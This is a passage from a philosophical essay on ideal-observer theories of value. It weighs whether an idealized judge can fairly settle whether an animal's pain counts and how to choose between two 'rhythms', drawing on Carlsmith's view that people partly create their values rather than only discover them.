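| The description of the judge is neutral about values | False | False | Moved to whoever describes the judge |
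| Actual people have reason to accept the verdict | Yes, because they already care | Not if they can't understand it | Moved to actual people |

The first premise is true only because the theories grant the judge perfect information, and a real designer would have to rely on limited sensors. The fourth is the weakest. Sympathy, impartiality and good judgement are excellent qualities in a judge, but a designer who requires them has already taken a position on what matters. Leaving them out wouldn't make the judge neutral either, because an informed judge without sympathy might be indifferent to the animal.

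Some choices of judge are still better than others. Correcting a judge's factual mistake is easier to justify than giving the judge a new desire, and a conclusion that holds under many idealizations is more credible than one that depends on the order in which the judge reads things. By both tests, the case for counting the animal's pain is strong. It would be almost as strong without an ideal observer, because people already object to pain and only need to learn that the animal feels it.

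People would need an ideal observer much more in the case of the two rhythms, but it is also much less able to help them there. Some reasonable idealization might value the difference between the rhythms, which is a reason to keep that difference in the model or in stored records, but not a reason to prefer A to B. If people eventually understand the rhythms and choose between them, Carlsmith would say that they are partly creating their values, not just discovering what an idealized version of themselves already wanted.
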